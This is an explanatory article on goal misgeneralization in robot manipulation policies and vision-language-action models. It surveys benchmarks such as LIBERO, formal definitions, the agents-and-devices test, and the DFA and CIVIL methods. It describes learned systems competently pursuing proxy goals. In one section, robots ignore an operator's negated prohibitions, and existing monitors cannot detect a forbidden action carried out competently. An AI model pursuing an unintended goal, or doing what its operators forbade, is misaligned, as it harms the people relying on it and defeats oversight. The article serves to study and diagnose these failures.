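# Goal misgeneralization in robot learning and language-conditioned manipulation

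## Robot policies and ambiguous training goals

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a learned system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In robot manipulation, for example, an arm that reliably picked up a mug during training might grasp a bowl instead, just as neatly. Researchers disagree about whether this description fits what their robots do, and the disagreement begins with how engineers train them.

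### Learning from demonstrations

Most learned manipulation systems run on a policy, a function that turns the robot's observations, and often a written instruction, into actions. The usual training method is imitation learning, also called behaviour cloning. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and commands, and each recording is called a demonstration. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) supplies 50 demonstrations for every task in a simulated benchmark, which human experts recorded by steering the arm with a 3D mouse.

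A demonstration is then a sequence of pairs: the observation oₜ at moment t, and the action aₜ that the person commanded. Training adjusts the policy π until its outputs match the recorded actions. With ℓ for the instruction, the quantity to minimise is

J(π) = average over all recorded moments t of L( π(oₜ, ℓ), aₜ )

where L, the loss, measures the gap between the predicted action and the recorded one. It can be as simple as the absolute difference between two sets of numbers.

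The formula has no term for the goal of the task. Liu and colleagues do define a goal for each task as a logical test on the state of the simulated world, such as whether the bowl is in the drawer, and the simulator uses this test to decide whether an attempt has succeeded. But a signal that arrives only at the moment of success is hard to learn from by trial and error, so they train by imitation, and the test never enters the loss. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026), a survey and position paper, makes the general point that imitation scores a policy only on how closely it resembles the demonstrator. Success enters the objective only if developers add a later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a reward scores what the robot achieves.

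Policies usually output an action chunk, a short run of future commands, which according to Zhang and Deng typically covers half a second to two seconds. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) reports that in current systems the policy takes in the latest camera images and an instruction that stays fixed for the whole task, outputs 10 to 50 future actions, and repeats the cycle once the arm has executed them. While the arm executes a chunk, the policy receives no new images, so it cannot react if someone moves the target. Errors also build up from one chunk to the next. Once the arm has drifted into a position that no demonstration covers, the policy has no example of how to recover.

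### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a vision-language model, a network trained on internet images and text that can answer questions about a picture. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an open VLA that later researchers often use as a base. The model's image encoder turns patches of the camera picture into vectors, and a small projector maps those vectors into the input space of Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters. From these vectors and the instruction, the language model produces an action as though it were text. The action consists of seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. Each number falls into one of 256 bins, and each bin replaces a rarely used entry in the language model's vocabulary. Training is ordinary next-token prediction, scored only on the action tokens, over 970,000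 demonstrations pooled from many robot datasets.

Newer VLAs keep the vision-language backbone and add an action expert, a smaller network that uses the backbone's internal features to refine random noise into a smooth chunk of continuous commands. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this type from Physical Intelligence, with a backbone of four billion parameters and an action expert of 860 million. Developers prefer generative methods mainly because one scene allows several good trajectories, which plain regression would average into a bad one. The training objective is still to make the recorded chunk as probable as possible, given the recent observations and the prompt.

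The design is attractive because the backbone has already learned from internet data which things people call mugs. Developers hope that this knowledge survives the robot training and provides grounding, the link between a word in the instruction and the right object in the camera image.

A pretrained VLA usually needs fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of demonstrations from one robot or benchmark. Fine-tuning teaches the model the robot's action format, camera placement and control rate, as well as the tasks themselves. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that OpenVLA needs 10 to 150 demonstrations per robot. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, used 500 per LIBERO suite and trained on them for at least 50,000 steps. Their recipe, with chunks of eight actions and an absolute-difference loss, raised OpenVLA's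 average success on LIBERO from 76.5% to 97.1%. Ai and colleagues write that earlier VLAs often struggled even with instructions from their own training data unless they were fine-tuned for the task. They report that π0.7 folds laundry and operates an espresso machine without this fine-tuning, though this is the developer's own evaluation.

Zhang and Deng describe general multimodal models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that write programs to call ready-made perception and motion routines. Without task-specific robot training, such a model ranks first among public policies at about 22% success, but each call takes tens of seconds. Imitation-trained VLAs remain the standard tool for fast, practised movements.

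### LIBERO

Researchers often test VLAs on LIBERO, normally using four of its suites, each with ten tasks and 500 demonstrations. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot must put a bowl on a plate, and the scene contains two bowls that differ only in position. In LIBERO-Object, the target object differs in each task. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and layout the same and changes only what the robot should do with them. LIBERO-Long has longer tasks with several steps.

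LIBERO-Goal uses one scene for ten tasks, so a policy needs the instruction to know which task is wanted. Most other scenes come with one task or very few, so the image largely gives the task away. *AxisGuide* (2026) shows that each task's target bowl in LIBERO-Spatial has its own typical region of the table, and *SemanticVLA* (2025) describes the object positions in LIBERO-Object as constant. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) regard it as a general habit of robot data collection to record demonstrations for only a few of the tasks that a scene would allow.

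In an early result that fits the pattern, Liu and colleagues found that policies given a pretrained language model's encoding of the full task description did no better than policies given an encoding of just the task number. Those policies were small and learned one task after another, so the result does not carry over directly to a modern VLA, but it shows that an instruction in LIBERO can work as a label whose meaning is irrelevant.

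### Fifty demonstrations of a red mug

Suppose an engineer records 50 demonstrations of a single instruction, "pick up the red mug". The mug stands on the same spot at the left of the table every time. A few other objects, none of them red, stand to the right. After fine-tuning, the robot picks up the mug on nearly every attempt. At least four rules would produce this behaviour:

- pick up the object that the instruction names;
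- pick up the red thing;
- pick up the thing on the left;
- make the usual movement: out to the left, down, close the gripper, lift.

At every recorded moment, all four rules yield the action that the person took. The loss J is therefore the same for each rule, and minimising J alone gives no basis for choosing between them. Five thousand demonstrations of the same kind would not break the tie. This agrees with a finding Zhang and Deng report from the literature that policies generalise better as the variety of scenes, objects and tasks grows, while repeated demonstrations within one scene help little after the first fifty or so.

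The instruction is the same sentence in all 50 recordings, so it carries no information about which action comes next, and training does not penalize a policy whose output does not depend on it.

The four rules fit equally well only in this idealised case. If the mug's position varied by several centimetres, a fixed movement would sometimes miss, and the fourth rule would fit somewhat worse than the others. The other three would remain tied as long as the mug was the only red thing and the only thing on the left. Other rules, such as "the thing with a handle", fit just as well. A trained network may also contain a blend of several rules rather than a single clean one.

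When the training loss does not determine which goal a policy learns, the pretrained backbone may influence which one it learns. OpenVLA compares policies trained on the same robot data from different vision-language models. Policies built on LLaVA and IDEFICS-1 performed about equally well in scenes with a single object. When there were several objects and the policy had to pick the one named in the instruction, the LLaVA policy's success rate was 35 percentage points higher, averaged over five tasks. Pretraining can therefore make a policy more likely to choose the named object, by an amount that varies a lot between backbones. The single-object tests did not reveal this difference.

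Policies can also rely on the images and neglect the instruction. Kim and colleagues found that policies on ALOHA, a two-armed robot with several cameras, sometimes followed instructions poorly, which they attributed to chance correlations in the images. In one of their tasks, the robot scoops a named ingredient into a bowl. The instruction becomes critical only once the arm holds the spoon and must move toward one of the ingredients, so the policy can imitate most of each demonstration without using it.

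### When conditions change

This ambiguity shows only under distribution shift, when the conditions in which the policy runs differ from those that produced the training data. The standard LIBERO tests involve little shift because, as Fang and colleagues point out, they use the same tasks as the demonstrations. A high score therefore need not mean that the policy follows the instruction. When Fang and colleagues withheld the instruction from the model that Kim and colleagues had fine-tuned, its success on LIBERO-Object stayed at about 98%. On LIBERO-Goal, where the image alone does not identify the task, its success fell from 97.9% to 10%.

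Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, sort such shifts by whether a single change to a base task alters the image, the instruction, the action an expert would take, or some combination of these. For the mug, a new tablecloth alters only the image, while moving the mug alters the image and the correct action. Asking for the bowl in an unchanged scene alters the instruction and the correct action. Painting the mug blue and asking for "the blue mug" alters the image and the instruction but not the correct action. In more than 1,600 trials on real robots, Gao and colleagues found that open VLAs often had trouble with changes to the instruction, even though their backbones were trained on huge text collections.

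Two terms help to describe what then goes wrong. The original target is the object that a scene went with in training, and the requested target is the one that the current instruction names. When the arm deliberately approaches or handles something other than the requested target, that is wrong-target behaviour, whatever its cause. The wrong target can be of four kinds:

- an object: the arm takes the original target although the instruction names another;
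- a colour: the arm takes something that shares the original target's colour but not its name;
- a location: the arm goes to the place where the target stood in training, even if the target has moved;
- a scene feature: a familiar background or layout sets off the task that went with it in training.

It is not always clear whether a robot policy is pursuing the wrong object or the wrong location. Fang and colleagues plotted where the gripper closed in 50 trials with π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model. With the training instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the original target. With a different but feasible instruction, they spread over both the requested target and the original one, and with no instruction, they centred mostly on the original one. Because the original target was in its usual place, the plot alone is consistent with either explanation.

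Researchers explain wrong-target behaviour in several ways. Some think the policy has learned a wrong goal, such as "the thing on the left", and pursues it competently. Others suspect that new lighting or a shifted camera disturbs the image features, so the policy can no longer locate the target object. A third group points to irrelevant features in the training data that happened to predict the right action. Merging datasets from many laboratories can add more of these false cues, because a particular table or camera angle predicts which tasks go with it. Others think the scene outweighs the instruction, so a familiar scene triggers the familiar task whatever the words. Still others think the robot has no target at all and is only repeating a movement it learned. These explanations overlap, since a false cue in the data may well be how a policy learns a wrong goal, but they lead engineers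 to different repairs, such as sturdier vision, more varied demonstrations, or a stronger influence for the instruction.

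## The view that the robot has learned a wrong goal

In the red-mug example, the operator picked up the right object in all 50 recordings, yet the policy may have learned to pick up whatever is red. Researchers who call this a wrong goal point out that the arm can still be fully skilled. It finds a red bowl, steers around the other objects and grips the rim properly, so more grasping practice would not help. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from specification gaming, in which a system exploits a mistake in its designers' feedback. In goal misgeneralization the feedback is correct, but more than one goal fits it.

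### Two definitions

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) defined goal misgeneralization for agents that learn from a reward, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Developers train an agent on a reward R, the intended objective, and then run it in changed conditions. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now earns little reward under R because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward R′, its behavioural objective.

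Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a platform game. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they placed it elsewhere, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, ran to the end and generally ignored the coin. Two wrong goals fitted this behaviour, "move right" and "go to the end wall", so they built levels in which the agent could pass through the wall. It ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, which favours "move right". In a maze variant, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did.

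A robot that learns from demonstrations has no R, so this definition does not cover it as it stands. Shah and colleagues offer a broader one for any learning system. It needs only a score by which training selects one model over another, and for a robot policy the imitation loss can serve as that score. The definition rests on two terms:

- A model is capable of a task in some setting if developers can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model from scratch.
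- Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, an observer can view that behaviour as doing the corresponding task well.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task but behaves consistently with some other goal. Langosco and colleagues' definition does not require this capability. Shah and colleagues classify a failure as one of capability if the model could not do the intended task in the new setting even after a little tuning, though they call their account of capability provisional.

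One of their examples resembles learning from demonstrations. An assistant searches for preference weights that explain a customer's past flight bookings. The customer, Alice, cares most about non-stop flights and also prefers cheap and daytime ones. She chose correctly in both past bookings, but each time the only non-stop flight left at night and was not the cheapest. Weights that favour expensive night flights therefore explain her choices perfectly, and an assistant with those weights goes on to book the flight she would like least.

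Langosco and colleagues are more cautious about applying the idea outside reinforcement learning. They write that capability failures and goal failures are hard to tell apart in supervised learning, where a system learns from examples of correct outputs. Imitation learning is a form of supervised learning. However, a robot arm gives more evidence about its goal than an image classifier, which outputs only one label per picture. The arm produces a whole path, so an observer can check whether paths from different starting points converge on the same thing.

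### The agents-and-devices test

Langosco and colleagues made "appears to optimise" precise with a method from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people can explain a system either by its mechanism or by its beliefs and goals. A device description is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent description names something the system tries to achieve. The test compares how well the two kinds of description predict a recorded path τ:

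p_agent(τ) = sum over goals R of p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = sum over devices d of p(τ | d) × η(d)

Here p(τ | R) is the probability that a system seeking R would produce the path τ, p(τ | d) is the same for a device d, and η is the weight the observer gives each goal or device in advance. Langosco and colleagues formally define a policy as misgeneralizing its goal if its reward in the new conditions is low and p_agent exceeds p_device on average over its paths there.

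Orseau and colleagues tried the comparison on a triangle moving through a small grid with coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description fit better. When it followed the walls, the device description fit better, because "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts its moves better than "it wants to avoid walls", though an observer may be tempted by the second reading. A purely reactive system can still suit an agent description. Their example is the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which can play at a high level without searching ahead. Its mechanism is a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

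Langosco and colleagues applied the test to four kinds of path in a 20 × 20 grid. Their goal-seeking model heads for some square with occasional errors, while their device model reacts only to the type of cell in front of it. The misfit scores below are negative log-likelihoods, so lower scores mean a better fit.

| Path | Misfit as agent | Misfit as device | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
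| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old goal square after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Follows one memorised route and moves at random off it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test classed the path to the old square as goal-seeking and the memorised route as a device, as the definition requires. This checks that the definition is coherent, but it is only weak evidence about real robots. Langosco and colleagues generated the paths by rule instead of recording a trained network, and their device observes very little of its surroundings. An arm with several cameras could have a much richer set of reflexes, which might explain its movements as well as a goal does. Langosco and colleagues also concede that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define and that the computation quickly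 becomes intractable in large, complex environments.

### The verdict on the red mug

To apply the definitions to the red-mug robot, the engineer needs a scene in which the four candidate rules send the gripper to different places. Suppose she puts a blue mug in the middle of the table, a red bowl on the right and a green cup on the left, a little away from where the red mug used to stand, and asks for the blue mug. A policy that follows the instruction takes the blue mug. One that has learned "the red thing" takes the bowl, and one that has learned "the thing on the left" takes the green cup. A policy that repeats the usual movement closes the gripper on nothing at the red mug's old spot.

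A single trip to the red bowl is little evidence that the robot has learned a wrong goal. To show that it has, the arm would have to reach the bowl when the bowl is moved and when the arm starts from an unfamiliar position, and it would have to adjust its grip to the bowl's shape. A goal would then predict the arm's movements better than a fixed reflex would. Because success at the requested task is also low, the behavior would meet Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization.

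Shah and colleagues also require that the robot be capable of picking up the blue mug in that scene. The engineer could test this by fine-tuning the policy on a few demonstrations of the new task and comparing it with a policy trained from scratch. A pretrained VLA would probably pass easily because it starts with much more knowledge, so the condition may exclude few cases in practice. It is also unclear what the capability includes. If the policy cannot link the words "blue mug" to the object, one engineer may call that a missing skill and another may call it the wrong goal. The fine-tuning test does not settle this, because a few demonstrations could either teach the link or change the goal.

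The trip to the empty spot is harder to classify. In the gridworld, the agent's behavior counted as goal-seeking because it reached the old goal square from many starting positions. By the same standard, "the place where the mug used to be" can be a goal for the arm if the arm reaches it from many starting positions. If the arm instead repeats the same displacement from every starting position, and so ends up somewhere different each time, it is a device.

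Whether a robot learns a wrong goal or only memorises actions may depend on its training data. Langosco and colleagues list two preconditions for goal misgeneralization: the training conditions must be varied enough to produce a robust skill, and some proxy must match the intended objective in training but stop matching it later. Without enough variety, they write, reinforcement learning tends to produce memorised action sequences. Fifty demonstrations with the mug in one spot supply many proxies but little variety, so if the same holds for imitation learning, a robot trained on them is a poor candidate for a wrong goal. A robot that has practised on many tables with many objects, always with a red target, is a better candidate.

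Both definitions also take the intended goal as given, although the person who asked for the red mug may have wanted any clean cup.

### Why a wrong goal can be worse than a clumsy arm

The distinction matters because some improvements that reduce clumsiness make the effects of a wrong goal worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the example of a policy that plans by using one learned model to predict the results of its actions and another to score them. Better prediction would normally reduce incompetent failures. But if the scoring model is systematically biased, better prediction lets the policy plan more competently towards the wrong result. Similarly, a steadier grip would make the mug robot lift the wrong object more reliably.

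Shah and colleagues observed the difference in harm in a single agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and achieved little. When they paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the partner skilfully, repeatedly incurred penalties, and scored far below an agent moving at random.

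In robotics, the concern is clearest for prohibitions. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) describes an operator who forbids the robot to touch a hazardous object or enter a restricted zone. In its simulated tests on LIBERO-Goal, adding a negation to the instruction had no detectable effect on which task OpenVLA carried out. Existing monitors for VLAs predict whether the instructed task will fail and are not designed to detect when the robot competently does something the operator has forbidden.

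Ngo and colleagues' argument applies to such robots only by analogy. The VLAs described earlier output action chunks directly, without a separate scoring model that could be biased. Ngo and colleagues use the phrase "internally-represented goals" only for policies that consistently choose behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to favoured outcomes. They consider it an important open question how far networks without an explicit planner do this.

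### Whether a policy that copies actions has a goal

The main objection is that the mug robot was trained by imitation, so there was no reward that it could have learned incorrectly. On this view, the robot's mapping from images to movements generalised badly, and talk of goals adds a purpose that the system never had. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) describes goal misgeneralization as similar to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on features that predict the answer only in training, but says that it emphasises shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies. This distinction supports the objection because a policy trained by imitation has no reward function, although the paper studies reinforcement learning and does not discuss robot arms.

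Defenders of the term reply that it describes behaviour. Shah and colleagues say their definition does not require a model to have an internal representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue it. Langosco and colleagues describe an agent that "appears to optimize" a different reward, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe policies that behave as if they pursued a proxy goal. In this sense, the mug robot has the goal "red thing" if that phrase predicts where its arm will go in new scenes.

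This answers the charge of mind-reading, but the term could then apply too widely, since almost any regular behaviour is consistent with some goal. Shah and colleagues look for a non-trivial task on which the model does nearly as well as possible, but they still count an image classifier that learned to detect snow instead of wolves, a textbook shortcut. If that qualifies, the word "goal" adds little for robots. Langosco and colleagues' comparison with devices is stricter. Both sides can use it to test whether the arm still moves toward the same wrong thing after the engineer changes the starting position, the layout and the obstacles. The word "goal" is justified only for a policy that passes this test.

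Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the term "goal misgeneralization" describes a failure but cannot be used to predict whether training will produce the intended goal or the other one. They also acknowledge that they deliberately designed many of their examples to show the effect, so the examples give little information about how common it is.

### What robotics researchers call the failure

Among the robotics papers of 2025 and 2026, *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* uses the term directly, describing a VLA that competently executes an excluded task as "an embodied instance of goal misgeneralization". Its method comes close to putting Shah and colleagues' definition into practice, because the researchers check all ten LIBERO-Goal success conditions at every step to see which task the robot carried out. They also report that they located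 the goal inside OpenVLA's network and found where it can be edited, which would weaken the claim that a copying policy has no goal. But the ten tasks share one scene and OpenVLA had trained on them, so the representation may indicate which practised task is under way without encoding an outcome that the robot could reach by new means.

Other researchers use terms that imply less than a wrong goal, or that imply a different cause. Fang and colleagues use "counterfactual failure" for a robot's failure on a feasible instruction that was not paired with its scene in training, and they blame "vision shortcuts". *LangForce* (2026) also uses "vision shortcut", and calls high scores that a policy could earn from the images alone an "illusion of instruction following". *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) uses "instruction shortcut" for an arm that goes to the named object's training location after the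 object has moved.

Two benchmark papers come closer to describing the robot as a device that repeats learned movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed instructions while keeping the scene the same, for example from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce". Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original action, which the paper attributes to fixed mappings from vision to action. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy that reached for the salad dressing after the experimenters had removed it, and concludes that the policy does not visually check that an object is present before starting to grasp. When the instruction was a meaningless string of letters, the arm still made nearly the same movement as in the original task, which the paper attributes to retrieving a memorised pattern.

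Some of these labels are compatible with a wrong goal. A robot that always takes the red object relies on a shortcut and fails on counterfactual instructions. If it takes the object skilfully in new layouts, it also meets the behavioural definition of goal misgeneralization. A memorised movement is a competing explanation, because an arm replaying one would not follow an object that moves. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports a stress test on LIBERO-Object with a policy in which instructions select among familiar behaviours. The policy chose the wrong target and then tracked that object when it was displaced. This result favours the wrong-goal explanation, although the paper's own term is "binding".

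## Asking users which features matter

Judging that a robot has learned the wrong goal requires knowing the right one. So far engineers have decided which goal is right, but household users may disagree. One person who asks for "my mug" will accept a glass one, while another considers the glass object a cup and does not want it. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, argue from such cases that designers cannot know in advance which features of a scene should change the robot's behaviour. On this view, training never determined the goal, and only the user can say what the robot got wrong. Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, had already suggested that training may be unable to capture the desired tasks fully.

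### State shifts and reward shifts

Peng and colleagues consider a policy trained in one set of starting scenes with a reward R, then run in new scenes for a user whose reward is R′. Their policies learn by imitation, so R only describes what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

In a state shift, the scenes differ from those in training. The user's mug may be glass when the factory trained the robot on ceramic and metal mugs, or a cat may wander into view. In a reward shift, the user wants something other than what the training reward described. The factory may have taught "get the fruit" using only apples, while the user is happy with any fruit. A robot that fetches only apples then satisfies the factory's reward but fails this user. The user's reward also determines whether a change in the scene matters. A new mug colour is task-irrelevant unless the user wants a mug of a particular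 colour.

Reward shift complicates data augmentation, a common remedy in which developers alter the training images but keep the recorded actions. A policy that has seen the same grasp paired with mugs of every colour learns to ignore colour, without a separate demonstration for each one. "I don't want to have to demonstrate with 30,000 mugs," Peng says in MIT EECS's *A faster way to teach a robot*. But the same augmentation would harm a user who does care about colour, so somebody has to specify which features are safe to vary.

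### From one failure to a new training set

Peng and colleagues' procedure, DFA, gets that answer from the user after a failure.

1. The robot attempts the task in the user's scene, and the user says whether it succeeded.
2. If it failed, the user steers the robot through the task once.
3. A program edits features of the scene, such as an object's colour, and runs the unchanged policy in each edited version. It looks for the smallest edit that makes the policy's actions match the user's demonstration. The run in that edited scene is called a counterfactual demonstration.
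4. The user compares the failed run with the counterfactual one and says whether the edited feature should matter to the task.
5. If it should not, the program copies the user's demonstration once for every value of that feature, changing the images and leaving the actions alone.
6. The program fine-tunes the policy on the demonstration and its copies. If the user still reports a failure, the cycle starts again.

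Users are shown a counterfactual run because a failure is hard to interpret on its own. When a robot sent to fetch a glass mug crashes into the coffee table, the user may blame the table or the mug's position, although the real cause was the glass. Seeing the robot succeed in the same room with a ceramic mug makes the cause much easier to spot. The robot cannot produce a successful run in the scene where it has just failed, so the search for a counterfactual needs the user's demonstration to define success.

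Step 3 solves a small optimisation problem. Let Φ(s) be a list of the features of scene s, with one entry for each feature j of each object i. Let s′ be the user's scene and s* an edited version of it. The program chooses the edit that gives

minimum of Σᵢⱼ 1[ Φᵢⱼ(s′) ≠ Φᵢⱼ(s*) ], subject to | a*ₜ − aʰₜ | < ε at every moment t

The bracket is 1 for each entry the edit changed and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of changes. In the condition, a*ₜ is the policy's action in the edited scene, aʰₜ is the user's action, and ε is the gap within which the two actions count as a match.

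Take the robot that trained on 50 demonstrations of a red mug, and suppose it learned "pick up the red thing". A user puts her blue mug on the familiar spot at the left and a red bowl on the right. She asks for the mug, and the arm goes to the bowl. She then steers the arm to the mug herself. With two objects and two features each, colour and shape, the scene has four entries, and the search would run roughly like this:

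| Edit to the scene | Entries changed | Where the arm goes | Match with the user's demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | The bowl | No |
| Bowl becomes grey | 1 | Unclear, since nothing is red | Not reliably |
| Mug becomes red | 1 | Either object, since both are red | Not reliably |
| Mug becomes red, bowl becomes grey | 2 | The mug | Yes |
| Mug becomes red, bowl disappears | 3 | The mug | Yes |

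If neither single edit produces a match, the smallest edit that works changes both colours. The user then sees the arm fetch a red mug from beside a grey bowl, and the system asks whether those colours should matter. If she wants any mug, she says no, and the program recolours both objects in the recording with every colour available to it, while the arm still goes to the mug. If she wants only the blue mug, because the red one belongs to her flatmate, the mug's colour is relevant and the program must not vary it. The policy and its failure are the same in both cases, but the correct training data differ.

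If a policy replays its usual movement, changing colours or shapes will not make the gripper reach a blue mug in a new position, so the search finds no counterfactual to show the user. This suggests a cause outside the listed features, but it does not distinguish a memorised movement from other causes, such as a displaced camera.

The matching condition compares actions, so a policy that reaches the right mug by a different route from the user's would count as a mismatch. Peng and colleagues note that the condition could use a distance between whole trajectories instead.

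### What users could and could not say

Peng and colleagues tested the idea in three simulated settings. In 2D Navigation, an agent moves across a plane to a coloured goal. In Minigrid, it must pick up a key, unlock a door and then reach a goal. In VIMA, a robot arm seen from above puts one object on another, and objects come in 29 shapes and 81 colours. The training scenes for 2D Navigation and Minigrid kept the goal in one place and had no distractor, and ten demonstrations were enough for each. The test scenes changed an object's colour or shape, added a distractor, or changed something outside the feature list, such as an object's location.

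A pilot study tested whether people can identify the relevant features without the counterfactual runs. Five participants worked on five VIMA tasks each, and none did better than chance. Two included irrelevant features. For "pick up the flower and put it on the pan", where only the two shapes matter, they added colours because they did not know how colour would affect the robot's behaviour. The other three left out relevant features. For "put it on the blue pan", they chose colour but forgot shape, because the goal they saw was already a pan and they did not imagine it as anything else.

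This qualifies the claim that users are best placed to say which features matter. They evidently cannot list those features themselves, but in this procedure they only have to accept or reject one proposed feature.

The main study collected 240 responses on 12 tasks from 20 participants, two of whom had worked with machine learning. For each task, a participant watched the failed run, chose the object and feature responsible, and said whether that feature should matter. The participant then watched the counterfactual run and answered again. Participants named the changed feature significantly more accurately after seeing the counterfactual in all three settings (p < .001), and the gain was largest in VIMA, which has by far the most features to choose from.

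Part of this gain may come from participants getting a second try at the same question. Peng and colleagues call the design between-subject, but in their procedure each participant answers first without the counterfactual and then with it. The counterfactual run also displays the edited feature, so participants had to notice a difference that the program had already found, which is easier than diagnosing the failure.

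The fine-tuning test covered only task-irrelevant changes. For each setting, the experimenters augmented the correct feature as often as participants had identified it, and a random feature the rest of the time. They compared this with augmenting every feature and with perfect feedback. More accurate feedback led to better performance after fine-tuning.

The result most relevant to reward shift is that participants correctly rejected the edit in 79% of cases where the edited feature mattered, such as when the task was "go to the blue object" and the counterfactual showed the robot succeeding with a red one. They answered differently when the same kind of change came with a broader task, such as going to any goal, so they were not simply approving every proposed edit. In the other 21% of cases, a system that acted on the answer could have trained the robot to ignore a property the user had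 asked for.

### How far the evidence reaches

The experimenters assigned each task a reward and wrote it into the task's wording, so the 79% measures how well participants apply a preference they were given, not their own, to a proposed edit. The study did not test whether real users differ about mugs and fruit as much as the argument requires.

Whether reward shift can explain a failure also depends on how the instruction is worded. "Get the fruit" leaves open whether a pear will do. "Pick up the tomato sauce" names the target, so if the arm goes for the alphabet soup, as *LIBERO-Plus* found, the policy has failed to act on a clear goal, and there is no preference to ask the user about. Many wrong-target failures in vision-language-action models are of this second type. The user's preferences explain them poorly, although DFA's search might still reveal which feature attracted the arm.

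DFA also needs a list of features that covers at least some of the causes of failure, and an image editor that can change any one of them convincingly. A simulator can easily supply both. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that real scenes could be endlessly cluttered, and they expect progress in image editing to help. DFA searches by brute force, and trying every combination of shape and colour for the four objects VIMA allows would require about 30 trillion scenes. Peng and colleagues shorten the search by using privileged knowledge of the order in which to check objects and by first testing whether an object's presence has any effect. They propose learning such shortcuts from earlier tasks.

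In the main study, an oracle, a program that always acts correctly, supplied the demonstration that a real user would have to give, so the results do not include the errors a person might make when steering an arm for the first time. All the robots were also simulated. MIT EECS reported plans for trials on real robots.

A last difficulty is that DFA treats every failure alike. Its opening example, a robot that crashes on the way to a glass mug, need not involve a wrong goal. Peng's 2023 thesis on the same framework, *Leveraging Humans to Detect and Fix Representation Misalignment*, distinguishes failing to infer the user's true reward from not knowing the correct actions in the desired state, but the search does not separate these errors. Recolouring the mug may restore success because the policy was pursuing red things, or because its vision had never learned to pick out blue ones. The user's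 answer and the augmented data would be identical in both cases. This may be an advantage for repair, but it means a successful DFA cycle is no evidence that the original goal was wrong.

### Showing the reasons during teaching

DFA queries the user only after a failure. Later researchers tried to collect the same information while the person is still teaching. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) observe that a demonstration records what a person did but not why. If a bowl always stands next to the cup, the robot cannot tell from the recordings which one the person was reaching for. They also derive this result for linear models. They add that automatic augmentation can make the problem worse when a user wants an object of a specific colour.

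In CIVIL, the teacher sticks small printed tags on the objects that matter, and a camera tracks the tags' positions. The teacher also gives spoken instructions during the demonstration, such as "pick up the cup". A vision model finds the objects that the teacher mentioned or tagged, and the program blacks out the rest of the image. The program also paints the tags out of the training images so that the policy cannot rely on them. In the first phase of training, a network learns from the blacked-out images to reproduce the teacher's actions, and part of its internal representation must match the tags' positions. In the second phase, another network learns to extract the same representation from the full images, so the robot needs neither tags nor speech when it works alone.

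In one simulated test much like the mug problem, a red block was always on the left or right of a table during training, never in the middle. After 120 demonstrations, the CIVIL policy almost always picked up the block from the middle, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time there. The gap was smaller in the familiar regions, where CIVIL succeeded over 80% of the time and the others over 50%. Part of the advantage came from extra "play" data, in which the researchers recorded the block's position in random places without demonstrating any action. CIVIL did not have this advantage in every task, and plain behaviour cloning did surprisingly well when the correct action depended on whether a light was on.

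Dai and colleagues planted false cues in tests on a real robot arm. For example, a yellow cup always stood behind the button the robot had to press, and a bowl always stood in front of the cup it had to pick up. At test time they broke these pairings and moved most targets to new places. CIVIL succeeded more often than the two comparison methods on all four tasks, with 10 to 20 demonstrations per task.

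In a user study of CIVIL, ten participants had five minutes to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, once with tags and speech and once without. The extra steps reduced the average number of demonstrations from about eleven to nine. Policies trained on seven minutes of pooled data per method succeeded in over 77% of trials with CIVIL and about 40% with behaviour cloning. Eight of the ten participants had interacted with robots before, and the tests covered only nine layouts, each repeated over three training runs.

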